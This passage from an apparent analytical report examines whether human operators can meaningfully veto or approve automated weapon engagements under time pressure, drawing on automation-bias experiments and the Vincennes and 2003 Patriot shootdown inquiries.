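If each review takes 10 seconds, three targets a minute keep the officer busy half the time, and the average target waits 5 seconds for its review to begin. At 4.2 targets a minute she is busy 70 percent of the time and the average wait is about 12 seconds. At 5.4 a minute she is busy 90 percent of the time and the average wait is 45 seconds. For the fast missile in the example, a review has to start within 15 seconds, so the average wait at 90 percent load is three times the limit, even though the officer still has idle moments. Waits get longer if some reviews take longer than others.

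The formula describes a steady stream of targets over a long period, and it overstates the queue when missed targets drop out, as missiles do. A raid is harder to handle than a steady stream because most of the targets come at once. The formula also leaves out tiredness and confusion. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. A commander who staffs a watch for the average rate of attack will therefore have too few people for the attacks that matter most.

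### Decision windows compared

Published figures for how long people have to decide in real situations come from very different kinds of source. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* covers a 2003 incident in which an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British jet. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* is an opinion article on Ukraine. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses nuclear warning and repeats press reports about Israeli strikes in Gaza.

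| Setting | Time | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicle against an anti-tank rocket | Milliseconds | The system's time to defeat the rocket | ARI |
| Base against rockets, shells and mortar rounds | Seconds | From radar detection to interception | ARI |
| Interceptor drones against a mass drone attack | Fractions of a second | The system's time to fire without approval | The Cipher Brief |
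| Destroyer against a ballistic missile | 9 to 15 seconds | The captain's time to choose | The commander of USS Mason |
| Patriot battery, 2003 | About one minute | The crew's time to decide | Ministry of Defence |
| Ukrainian strikes with drones | Minutes, down from days | From finding a target to attacking it | The Cipher Brief |
| Strikes in Gaza on people marked by software | About 20 seconds | Reported review of each target | Amoroso and colleagues |
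| Nuclear missile attack | Under 30 minutes | From launch to impact | Amoroso and colleagues |

The figures don't all measure the same thing. The nuclear figure is the missile's whole flight time, but a leader has only part of that to decide, because detection, checking and sending orders also take time. Leaders may also have to consult others in that time. The Gaza figure is how long a reviewer reportedly spent, which may be much less than the time available to change the outcome.

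Even the figures for a single event can conflict. ARI puts the Patriot operator's time at less than ten seconds from detecting the jet to hitting it. FlightGlobal reported that the battery destroyed the aircraft at a range of 25 kilometres and that its operators had less than a minute to decide. The interceptor would have had to average 2,500 metres a second to cover that distance in ten seconds, even if the crew had fired at the moment of detection. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three minutes from when the system misclassified the jet to when the missile destroyed it. This can be consistent with a minute to decide, because the crew also had to track the jet and query its identity, and the missile had to reach it. The official figure of about a minute is the most credible for the decision itself.

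For drone swarms, the number of drones matters more than the flight time of each. A single reviewer would have ten minutes to assess one drone that was ten minutes away, but only six seconds for each drone if there were 100. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring a person to approve every interception can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules set beforehand. The argument is much weaker when friendly aircraft are flying among the drones.

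Cyber operations have no typical window for intervention, because code has no flight path that defenders could use to calculate when it will arrive. An intruder may sit in a network for months and then erase its files in seconds. Defenders who find the intruder early have time to consult lawyers and allies. If they notice only once files are missing, it is too late to prevent that damage, although they may still be able to stop it from spreading. The side planning a cyber operation chooses when to begin, so its window can be as long as for any other planned strike.

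### Imposed and chosen shortages of time

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time that is inherently scarce from time that becomes scarce because commanders expect people to keep pace with a machine. Their example of inherent scarcity is nuclear warning, where a missile's flight time limits the time available to respond. Some officials hope that artificial intelligence could analyse sensor data faster and so leave more of the half hour for the decision. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. A system with excellent average accuracy can still produce a rare false alarm, it can make mistakes that no human observer would make, and its reasoning may be too opaque to check quickly. A responsible leader would have to verify the warning, which could take up the time the software had saved.

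Suppose the software delivers a warning three minutes sooner. If people need four extra minutes to check it, the leader has one minute less than before, but if they need only one, she gains two. Only the extra checking time counts, because leaders would also have to verify a warning from older equipment. Amoroso and colleagues don't measure how much sooner warnings arrive or how much extra checking they need. Their argument is therefore a good reason to test such software before relying on it, but it doesn't show that the software can never help.

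Their example of chosen scarcity is Gaza. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, from anonymous sources, that Israeli forces used software to produce lists of targets and that output rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source said commanders judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another said he spent about 20 seconds on each person the software had marked, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The figures come from separate articles and may describe different lists, but at 100 targets a day, ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts would have 48 minutes for each target. Commanders control both the number of reviewers and the daily output, so they could have allowed more time for each target without any change in what the enemy did.

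Ukraine's Avengers software identifies up to 12,000 targets a week in drone and camera footage, according to The Cipher Brief. At that rate, it finds one about every 50 seconds. Ukrainian officials say people still validate the targets. Whether they can do so properly depends on how many people share the work and whether they are allowed to leave a target for later.

A practical way to tell the two kinds of shortage apart is to ask what would be lost by waiting. If an ammunition depot will still be there tomorrow, another hour of review would do little harm, and a 20-second limit is a choice. If a missile is 25 seconds from the last moment at which the ship can intercept it, no commander can give the crew another minute. Many targets fall between these cases. A mobile launcher may drive away during legal review, but the attacker can sometimes keep watching it and strike later.

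Earlier choices also affect how much time a crew has, even when the shortage looks purely physical by the time they face it. In the example, detecting the missile 10 kilometres farther out would give the officer 12 more seconds against the fast missile and 33 more against the slow one. FlightGlobal reported that the Patriot battery in Kuwait was working alone because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. The crew couldn't have changed that in the minute they had, but their superiors had had more time.

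When one side chooses to field faster weapons, it can reduce the time the other side has for human intervention. ARI concedes that a mandatory five-second delay would put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that attack at machine speed. This is a serious objection to the delay where the two sides' weapons meet directly, as when a ship has to stop an incoming missile. It is much weaker for planned strikes, because an enemy's faster targeting software doesn't shorten the time available to strike a target such as a depot.

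## Do people catch a machine's errors when time is short?

An operator who has time to stop a machine must still notice that it is wrong. In experiments, people often miss a machine's errors even when the information needed to spot them is on the screen, and they miss more when they are rushed or overloaded. Most of these experiments used flight simulators or computer tasks, and some had only a dozen participants, so they are better evidence of how people fail than of how often they do.

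### Approval and veto compared

Automation researchers call approval "management by consent" and veto "management by exception". Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared both with manual control in 2002. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones, and for some of them the computer's suggestions were wrong 5 percent of the time. Approval had clear performance advantages over veto and manual control. These advantages may not be dependable, though. Cummings and Mitchell point out in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a later study by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference.

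In the simulated drone experiment where they measured waiting times, Cummings and Mitchell also counted how often a drone destroyed the wrong target. The operator occasionally received a text message saying that a target was no longer on the list. In one of the four versions, the computer fired unless the operator vetoed it, while in the other three the operator armed and fired each weapon herself.

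Operators with the veto had less to do, which left them more time to watch the screens, and they seemed to understand the current situation best. Yet they destroyed more wrong targets than operators who fired by hand with the same graphical timeline. Cummings and Mitchell suspect that the operators with the veto were content to let the computer fire and didn't check each release against the updated list. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence against the veto. Operators who fired by hand from a plain table of text also made more of these mistakes than those who had the timeline, so a poor display may do as much harm as a veto.

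Workload had a clearer effect. In the sessions with seven unexpected events, the operators destroyed one wrong target in at most 24 chances to make this mistake, or about 4 percent. In the sessions with 13 unexpected events, they destroyed seven in at most 36 chances, or about 19 percent.

Overloaded operators coped in different ways. One dealt with only two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, missed six targets and left a drone circling for nearly five minutes before he noticed it had stopped its mission. Ignoring some of the drones worked better in this exercise, where a neglected drone mostly wasted time. But if drones fire unless the operator vetoes it, a neglected drone can also fire. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a veto may be unsuitable when a mistaken weapon release would have very serious consequences, even if it lets operators achieve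 more overall.

Air traffic researchers found another difficulty with the veto when they asked working controllers, pilots and dispatchers to resolve imagined future incidents together. A controller who steps in early has trouble justifying it because nothing has gone wrong yet, but one who waits until the problem is obvious has to take over a situation that is already getting worse. Software that alerts controllers to exceptions doesn't solve this, because its designer must choose an alert threshold, which will usually be too early or too late. A weapons supervisor probably has the same difficulty, since her doubts about a target are hardest to defend early on, when a veto would be easiest to carry out.

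### Why pilots approve the wrong action

A person may approve a machine's action without understanding it, even though requiring approval ought to be safer because nothing happens until she agrees. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have noticed before letting the automation go ahead. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so neither refused the action nor stepped in.

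*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides the conflicts into two kinds. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. For example, it might tell the pilot to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is reasonable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect. Pilots were particularly bad at catching implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

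*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review, gives an example of automation that does more than the pilot asked. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude limits stored for the descent. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but not if it is only moving to a parallel runway. The pilot sees the new runway on the display, as she expected, and doesn't look for missing limits. Pilots in modern cockpits mostly check whether the aircraft is doing what they asked, so they are less likely to notice anything extra it does.

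A crew approving an attack could make a similar mistake. Suppose an officer is reviewing an attack on a launcher, and the software has also assigned a second weapon to a vehicle parked beside it. She would check that the launcher was the right one, but unless the display drew attention to the second weapon, her approval would cover an attack she had never considered.

Time pressure makes this worse. According to research that Olson reviews, hurried people consult fewer sources or read them more superficially. They give more weight to the sources they consider most important, and they tend to stick with one strategy even when it isn't working. An officer who considers the machine's label the most important item on the screen will therefore rely more on it when she is hurried, and less on the details that might contradict it.

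A fatal accident in Colombia in 1995 shows how long it can take to discover an error under pressure. The crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali had accepted an unexpected change of approach and was short of time. They meant to enter a navigation point called Rozo but typed only "R", and the computer selected a radio beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft began to turn almost all the way round, and the crew took nearly a minute to realise it was off course. They were descending among mountains, and the aircraft hit one. A destroyer captain deciding how to respond to a ballistic missile has at most 15 seconds.

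Automation that prepares an action can also leave people less able to judge it. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, one version of the system automatically loaded air traffic control instructions into the flight computer. Pilots using it knew less about their aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice the error in an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft began to climb, some looked for a fault in the autopilot, although it was doing what they had approved.

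In his doctoral thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots missed more conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control. They also missed more if they had low trust in the automation, since distrust alone doesn't help a pilot know where to look. Telling a weapons crew to be sceptical of its software may therefore achieve little unless the crew also knows how the software tends to fail. These publications come from the same line of research and probably overlap in their data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

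### Following wrong advice

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice.

In 1999 the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people catch a computer aid's errors by giving students a simulated flying task in which they had to watch gauges and respond to events. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, its users responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. Users had in effect treated the lack of an alert as a reason to stop checking the gauges. When the aid recommended something wrong, its users followed it in about two thirds of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

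In a weapon system, an operator would make an error of commission by approving a shot at an airliner that the display shows as a missile, and an error of omission by failing to look for a missile that the display never shows. A veto can't prevent that error of omission.

Time-critical military planning has produced similar results. In tests of software for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, which Cummings reported in 2004, more automation did not always lead to better decisions, and the potential for automation bias became apparent. In one experiment that Olson cites, pilots often accepted a risky route from a flight-planning aid that had not accounted for where a storm was heading. Olson argues that pilots can lose authority to a planning aid if its calculations are too complicated for them to check, even though they keep the formal right to refuse its plan.

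*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on simulated decisions to kill, with 558 people in total. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify an unmarked image as one or the other and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. Between their first answer and their final decision, a robot or other artificial agent gave its opinion. The researchers had warned participants that the agent could be wrong, and they generated its opinions at random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds about two thirds of the time. Accuracy fell from about 70 percent for first answers to about 50 percent for final answers.

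The experiment shows that people will give up a correct judgement for worthless advice even after being asked to imagine that lives depend on it. But the participants had only glimpsed the images and had little other information, so they had reason to doubt themselves. An officer who has watched a track for several minutes and knows where friendly aircraft are supposed to be might stick to her judgement more firmly. If she too has had only a glimpse, she is in much the same position as the participants.

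A machine's errors can be harder to catch when it is usually right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. They also point out that artificial intelligence now tends to fail by producing plausible but false output, rather than by malfunctioning obviously, which would alert the user. A fluent explanation from a language model might therefore make a wrong target look better supported than a bare label would.

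### Rejecting right advice

People also reject correct advice from machines. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people prefer their own judgement to an algorithm's despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. In air defence this can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the identification.

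Horowitz and Kahn examined both errors in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. In a military targeting task, participants made an identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This design separates people who gave up a correct answer from those who kept a wrong one. People with the least experience of artificial intelligence were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much, but this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make a crew more confident in its software without making it better at spotting mistakes.

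People's responses to a machine also depend on the kind of errors it has made before. In simulated drone missions, operators whose aid gave false alarms became less willing to act on its alarms. Operators whose aid missed problems relied less on its silence and watched the instruments more closely. Reluctance to act on alarms is dangerous for a ship's crew, since the next alarm may be a real missile, but closer monitoring can be useful. An overall trust score would not distinguish between these two responses.

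People may also disagree with a machine because they use different criteria. In experiments on aircraft warnings, people differed from the automatic system in how they decided when an alert was needed and which manoeuvre to make. A pilot who takes time to verify a warning may therefore reject it even when the pilot and the system both have accurate information. People reacted more consistently when the display showed the criteria behind the warning.

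Time pressure can push people towards accepting a machine's wrong advice or rejecting its correct advice. It raises reliance on the machine when advice is the quickest thing to read and checking it takes effort. It can lower reliance when a person has already formed a view, because hurried people tend to stay with one strategy, and later advice gives them one more thing to consider. Kahn and colleagues describe the Vincennes crew as replacing correct output with its own wrong judgement under extreme stress. Whether an officer forms a view before seeing the machine's recommendation therefore matters to the designer of a veto, because haste may make her defend a view she already holds or adopt the machine's if she has none.

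Blame may also influence which error people prefer. Psychologists have consistently found that people blame others less for harm caused by doing nothing than for equal harm caused by acting. If an officer does nothing, an attack that requires approval is stopped, but one that is only subject to a veto goes ahead. Replacing approval with a veto may therefore make officers more comfortable letting a doubtful attack proceed, because they may be blamed less for staying silent than for cancelling a correct shot and visibly causing the loss that follows. None of the experiments described here tested this directly.

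### When a person and a machine do better together

The case for shared control usually assumes that a person and a machine will correct each other's mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The difference was small but statistically significant, at 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did do better than people working without help.

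An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a machine alone classifies 90 of 100 objects correctly, and a person alone classifies 80 correctly. When they work together, the person overrules the machine in 15 cases and accepts its answer in the rest. She corrects a mistake in five of those 15 cases and replaces a right answer with a wrong one in the other ten. Together they get 85 right, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the machine would.

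The average includes opposite results. Combining people and machines tended to improve on both when the people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the machine was better. A person who is good at a task is probably also better at judging when the machine has failed at it. Combining the two also tended to worsen results in tasks that required a decision and improve them in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. Approving an attack is a decision, so it is the kind of task in which the combination tended to do worse.

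These results don't justify removing the person from every task at which a machine scores higher. The meta-analysis measured average performance, which can treat all mistakes as equally serious. If the five errors the person corrected in the example involved airliners and the ten she introduced involved decoys, she prevented more harm than she caused. Most of the experiments also involved tasks very different from combat. Still, they undermine the idea that a human check can only add safety. Whether a check makes a system safer depends on what the person knows that the machine doesn't, and on how harmful her own mistakes are.

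### The share of errors stopped

The two conditions for stopping an error, answering in time and recognising it, combine into a simple formula:

share of errors stopped = chance of answering in time × chance of recognising the error.

Suppose a supervisor answers in time in 80 percent of cases and recognises half the errors in those cases. She then stops 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of all errors. Out of 50 errors, she stops 20, fails to recognise 20, and doesn't answer in time for the other 10. Answering in time in every case would raise the number stopped to 25, while recognising every error she looked at would raise it to 40.

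Both chances depend on how long she takes. If she must answer within a few seconds, she might answer 95 percent of the time but recognise only 30 percent of errors, which would stop about 14 of the 50. If she takes much longer, she might recognise 70 percent of errors but answer in time only 40 percent of the time, which would also stop 14. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an order to answer faster can reduce the number of errors a crew catches. The second chance in the formula must therefore be the chance of recognising an error in the time she actually takes, which a test without a deadline would overstate.

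The formula also omits the correct attacks the supervisor cancels. Suppose the machine proposes 1,000 engagements, of which 50 are wrong, and the supervisor rejects 5 percent of the correct ones she reviews. The table compares the results with a veto and with approval, using the same 80 percent chance that she answers and 50 percent chance that she recognises an error.

| | Veto | Approval |
|---|---|---|
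| Wrong attacks carried out | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong attacks prevented | 20 | 30 |
| Correct attacks carried out | 912 | 722 |
| Correct attacks prevented | 38 | 228 |

With a veto, she prevents 38 correct attacks and only 20 wrong ones. She is ten times as likely to reject a wrong proposal as a correct one, but far more of the proposals are correct. The veto is still worth having if a wrong attack does more than 1.9 times as much harm as missing a correct one. That is almost certainly true near an airliner's route, but it may not be when defending a ship against missiles over empty sea.

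Changing from veto to approval prevents ten more wrong attacks but also 190 more correct ones, so approval is better only if a wrong attack does more than 19 times the harm of missing a correct one. The threshold is the same as for choosing a default at the same error rate, because veto and approval differ only in what happens to proposals that nobody answers.

A more accurate machine reduces what the supervisor contributes. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 proposals were wrong, and the machine's good record lowered the share of errors she recognised from 50 percent to 20. She would stop one or two of them, and eight or nine wrong attacks would go ahead, compared with 30 before. The arrangement would be safer, but almost all of the improvement would come from the machine. An armed force that cited her veto as the safeguard would be relying on the weaker part of the arrangement.

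### How far the findings apply to trained crews

Experienced people also miss a machine's errors. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study flew the aircraft in question, and they still missed conflicts. In another simulator study, nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed didn't notice the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concluded that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

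The best evidence that military training helps comes from West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets the same identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had given the public, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm. The opposite result was also plausible, because officers who feel the pressure of a fast battlefield might hand too much over to a machine. But cadets also learn about military technology and know that they may one day depend on it in combat.

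The comparison between cadets and the public can't show that training caused the difference. People who choose the army, and whom the army selects, may have differed from the public before training. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. They volunteered for a small course credit, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey. They were also answering a survey, with a median length of 12 minutes, rather than responding to a real missile attack. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that error rates from the general public apply directly to officers.

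Training can also make automation bias worse, as it may have done for Patriot crews who were encouraged to trust the system. A drill in which the machine is always right rewards trainees for approving quickly. It would make them more likely to answer in time but probably less likely to recognise an error, even as their scores improved.

A warship's crew may be better or worse at catching errors than participants in laboratory experiments. Crew members can divide the work and question one another, whereas most experiments test people alone. Crews also practise with the same equipment for months, while Cummings and Mitchell's participants had two hours of training at most. But researchers have to include enough errors to measure, so participants meet one every few minutes. A crew may go for months without seeing a serious error, and people check least after a long run of correct output.

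The experiments also made errors easier to catch than they may be in combat. The students' gauges were always right, and the drone operators received a message about every cancelled target, so a careful person could have found each error. In combat, the radar track that caused the machine's error may be the only information the officer has about the object, and training could not then help her recognise the mistake.

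## What do the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns show about human override?

Official inquiries into two air defence systems show in detail how crews in combat used, or failed to use, the information their computers gave them. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's computers were tracking accurately. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly jets after false alarms from their computers.

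### Seven minutes in the Persian Gulf

Iran Air 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47 Greenwich time on 3 July 1988, with about 290 people on board. The Iranian air force used the same airport and had moved F-14 fighters there about a week earlier. When the airliner took off, the Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for four minutes. Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed what followed from data tapes, radio recordings and testimony in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

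| Time | The airliner, from the ship's data | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew sends the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14; one of the ship's guns jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer tells headquarters that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
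| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire and the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, a petty officer begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The missile hits |

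The F-14 label came from a reading taken from the wrong place. The airliner's transponder, which answers radio queries with a code, sent only a civil code throughout the flight. But an operator's device for reading transponders didn't follow the aircraft he had selected, and he left it pointed at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. Another operator then tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers. When an officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

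The report that the airliner was descending was wrong. The tapes show it climbing from takeoff until the missile hit it, but several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at about the time of the shot. The aircraft fell through that height 33 seconds after the impact.

Rogers's large screen couldn't show altitude in real time. To check it, he would have had to read a smaller console display, which he usually left to people with better training. His air warfare adviser had such a display directly in front of him but didn't check it before passing on the report of a descent. He testified that he had "no reason to doubt" those who reported it.

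Rogers had known about the aircraft for three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and he had spent most of that time focused on the gunboats. The first report that the aircraft was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision, which was too little time to investigate but enough to check its altitude.

The firing procedure on the Vincennes required many human actions, but it gave no extra protection because none of them required anyone to check the target again. One operator asked the system for permission more than 20 times to direct a radar beam at the target, because a colleague hadn't completed the authorization. After Rogers turned the key, 17 seconds passed before launch and another 21 before impact.

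Formally, the ship held fire until its captain, Rogers, approved. But the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. Rogers was therefore reasoning as if the default were to fire. The unanswered warnings counted against the aircraft, though Fogarty thought its pilot was probably too busy climbing to monitor the distress frequency.

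### Why the crew believed in the F-14

Because the tapes and the testimony differed so sharply, Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The petty officer who reported the descent believed he was watching an F-14 that was ignoring warnings, and an attacking F-14 would probably descend. Fogarty also thought the man might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling, or might have called out only ranges, which others heard as altitudes. The evidence doesn't show which happened.

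The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* includes a 1992 thesis that starts from the same inquiry but looks at organizational factors instead of stress. Fogarty's findings offer some support for this approach. Rogers had moved his best air defence officer into a role coordinating several ships, which left a less experienced officer in charge of the ship's own air picture. The petty officer thought this replacement was weak and took the lead himself. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of U.S. Central Command, concluded that the change had removed a double check.

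*Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the Vincennes accident, and the Patriot accidents of 2003, to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. An earlier Patriot failure illustrates the argument. The computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. On the Vincennes, it clearly mattered that the transponder reader didn't follow the target as it moved and that the large screen didn't show altitude. Crowe recommended that the screen show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. These explanations don't rule out stress, but nobody can order a crew not to be frightened, so they are more useful to a designer.

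The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, is a rough comparison. Two of its crew recalled identifying the aircraft as an Iranian passenger flight, and its captain recalled judging that it was no threat. He had reasons that Rogers lacked, because the aircraft was on course to pass the Sides and he wasn't in a gunfight. Still, people with similar radar information reached the right answer in the same few minutes.

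The reviewers disagreed about whether knowing the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and this one was still approaching without answering. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. If Crowe was right, a better display would have helped only a little, and labeling the aircraft "assumed enemy" at takeoff had already contributed much to the decision to fire.

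The data were good, but Aegis had not recognised the aircraft as an airliner. Crowe stressed that people still had to judge an aircraft's type. The inquiry therefore does not fully support Kahn and colleagues' account, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by the system. The crew first trusted a misleading transponder reading, then disregarded the accurate altitude that contradicted it.

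### Patriot in automatic mode

A Patriot crew must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode but has only a veto in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He thought the logic of that mode was reasonable for Safeguard but unsuitable for lower, more crowded skies, where Patriot was much more likely to misidentify an aircraft.

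The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. But it used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because the missiles left too little time for people to take part in each step. Hawley argues that the apparent success made the Army complacent. He wrote a paper on the risks in 1992, but says he made no progress with the people developing the system and its training.

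Late on 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. As one of the jets began its descent, the crew's computer displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to respond. They queried the jet's transponder, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen aboard.

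The Ministry of Defence found that the computer's criteria were too broad, because the Army had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had probably lost power, a fault that didn't always trigger a cockpit warning. An unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used might still have identified it, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes. The flight path, the symbol and the lack of a transponder reply therefore all seemed to the crew to indicate a missile. But the computer had derived the symbol partly from the other two, so it wasn't independent evidence.

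The battery also lacked its main communications equipment and reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The ministry and FlightGlobal describe it as operating autonomously, meaning that it was working apart from headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The ministry wrote that the crew launched the missile.

After this accident, commanders wanted an extra check before any shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. With this change, a shot should have needed something close to human approval, instead of going ahead unless someone vetoed it.

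On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare the launchers and either didn't know or had forgotten that his batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired and destroyed an F/A-18. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White of the U.S. Navy, had been returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004).

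In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar, believing it belonged to an enemy missile system. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the jet, and that the pilot bombed the radar in response. This time the machine's error came first, and a person then mistook a friendly system for an enemy one.

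### Competing explanations for the Patriot losses

U.S. Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators concluded that the crew had followed procedures and that the jet's transponder failure had led the system to misidentify it. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the computer's criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. The British account is more useful for judging override because it covers what the crew could have done differently. The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet, since its flight path was about to change. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

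The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight certain successes and one probable. It therefore judged the missile defence a substantial success. But it found that the system for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that batteries shared too little information with other air defences. It called for more operator control.

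The board's main argument was that friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during those 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile. As an illustration, if the software had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one friendly sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so 82 percent of its alarms would have been false. A crew trained for a heavy missile attack would expect most alarms to be real.

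### Does supervising a machine take more training?

Hawley argues that automation handles the clear cases and leaves the ambiguous ones to operators, who need both time and expertise to deal with them. Operators also get little practice, because they may wait all day for a single minute of danger. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted Patriot naively, prepared its crews badly, and failed to recognise that supervising a machine is a different job from operating one. Breaking Defense quotes him as saying that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

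The Tornado inquiry found that the Patriot crew were fully trained by the Army's standards, but that their training hadn't concentrated on spotting false alarms or on the particular threat from Iraq. More hours of the same drills might have made them fire sooner. Better training would not have supplied the missing codes or repaired the Tornado's transponder, but it could have taught the crew that an unanswered identification query proved little.

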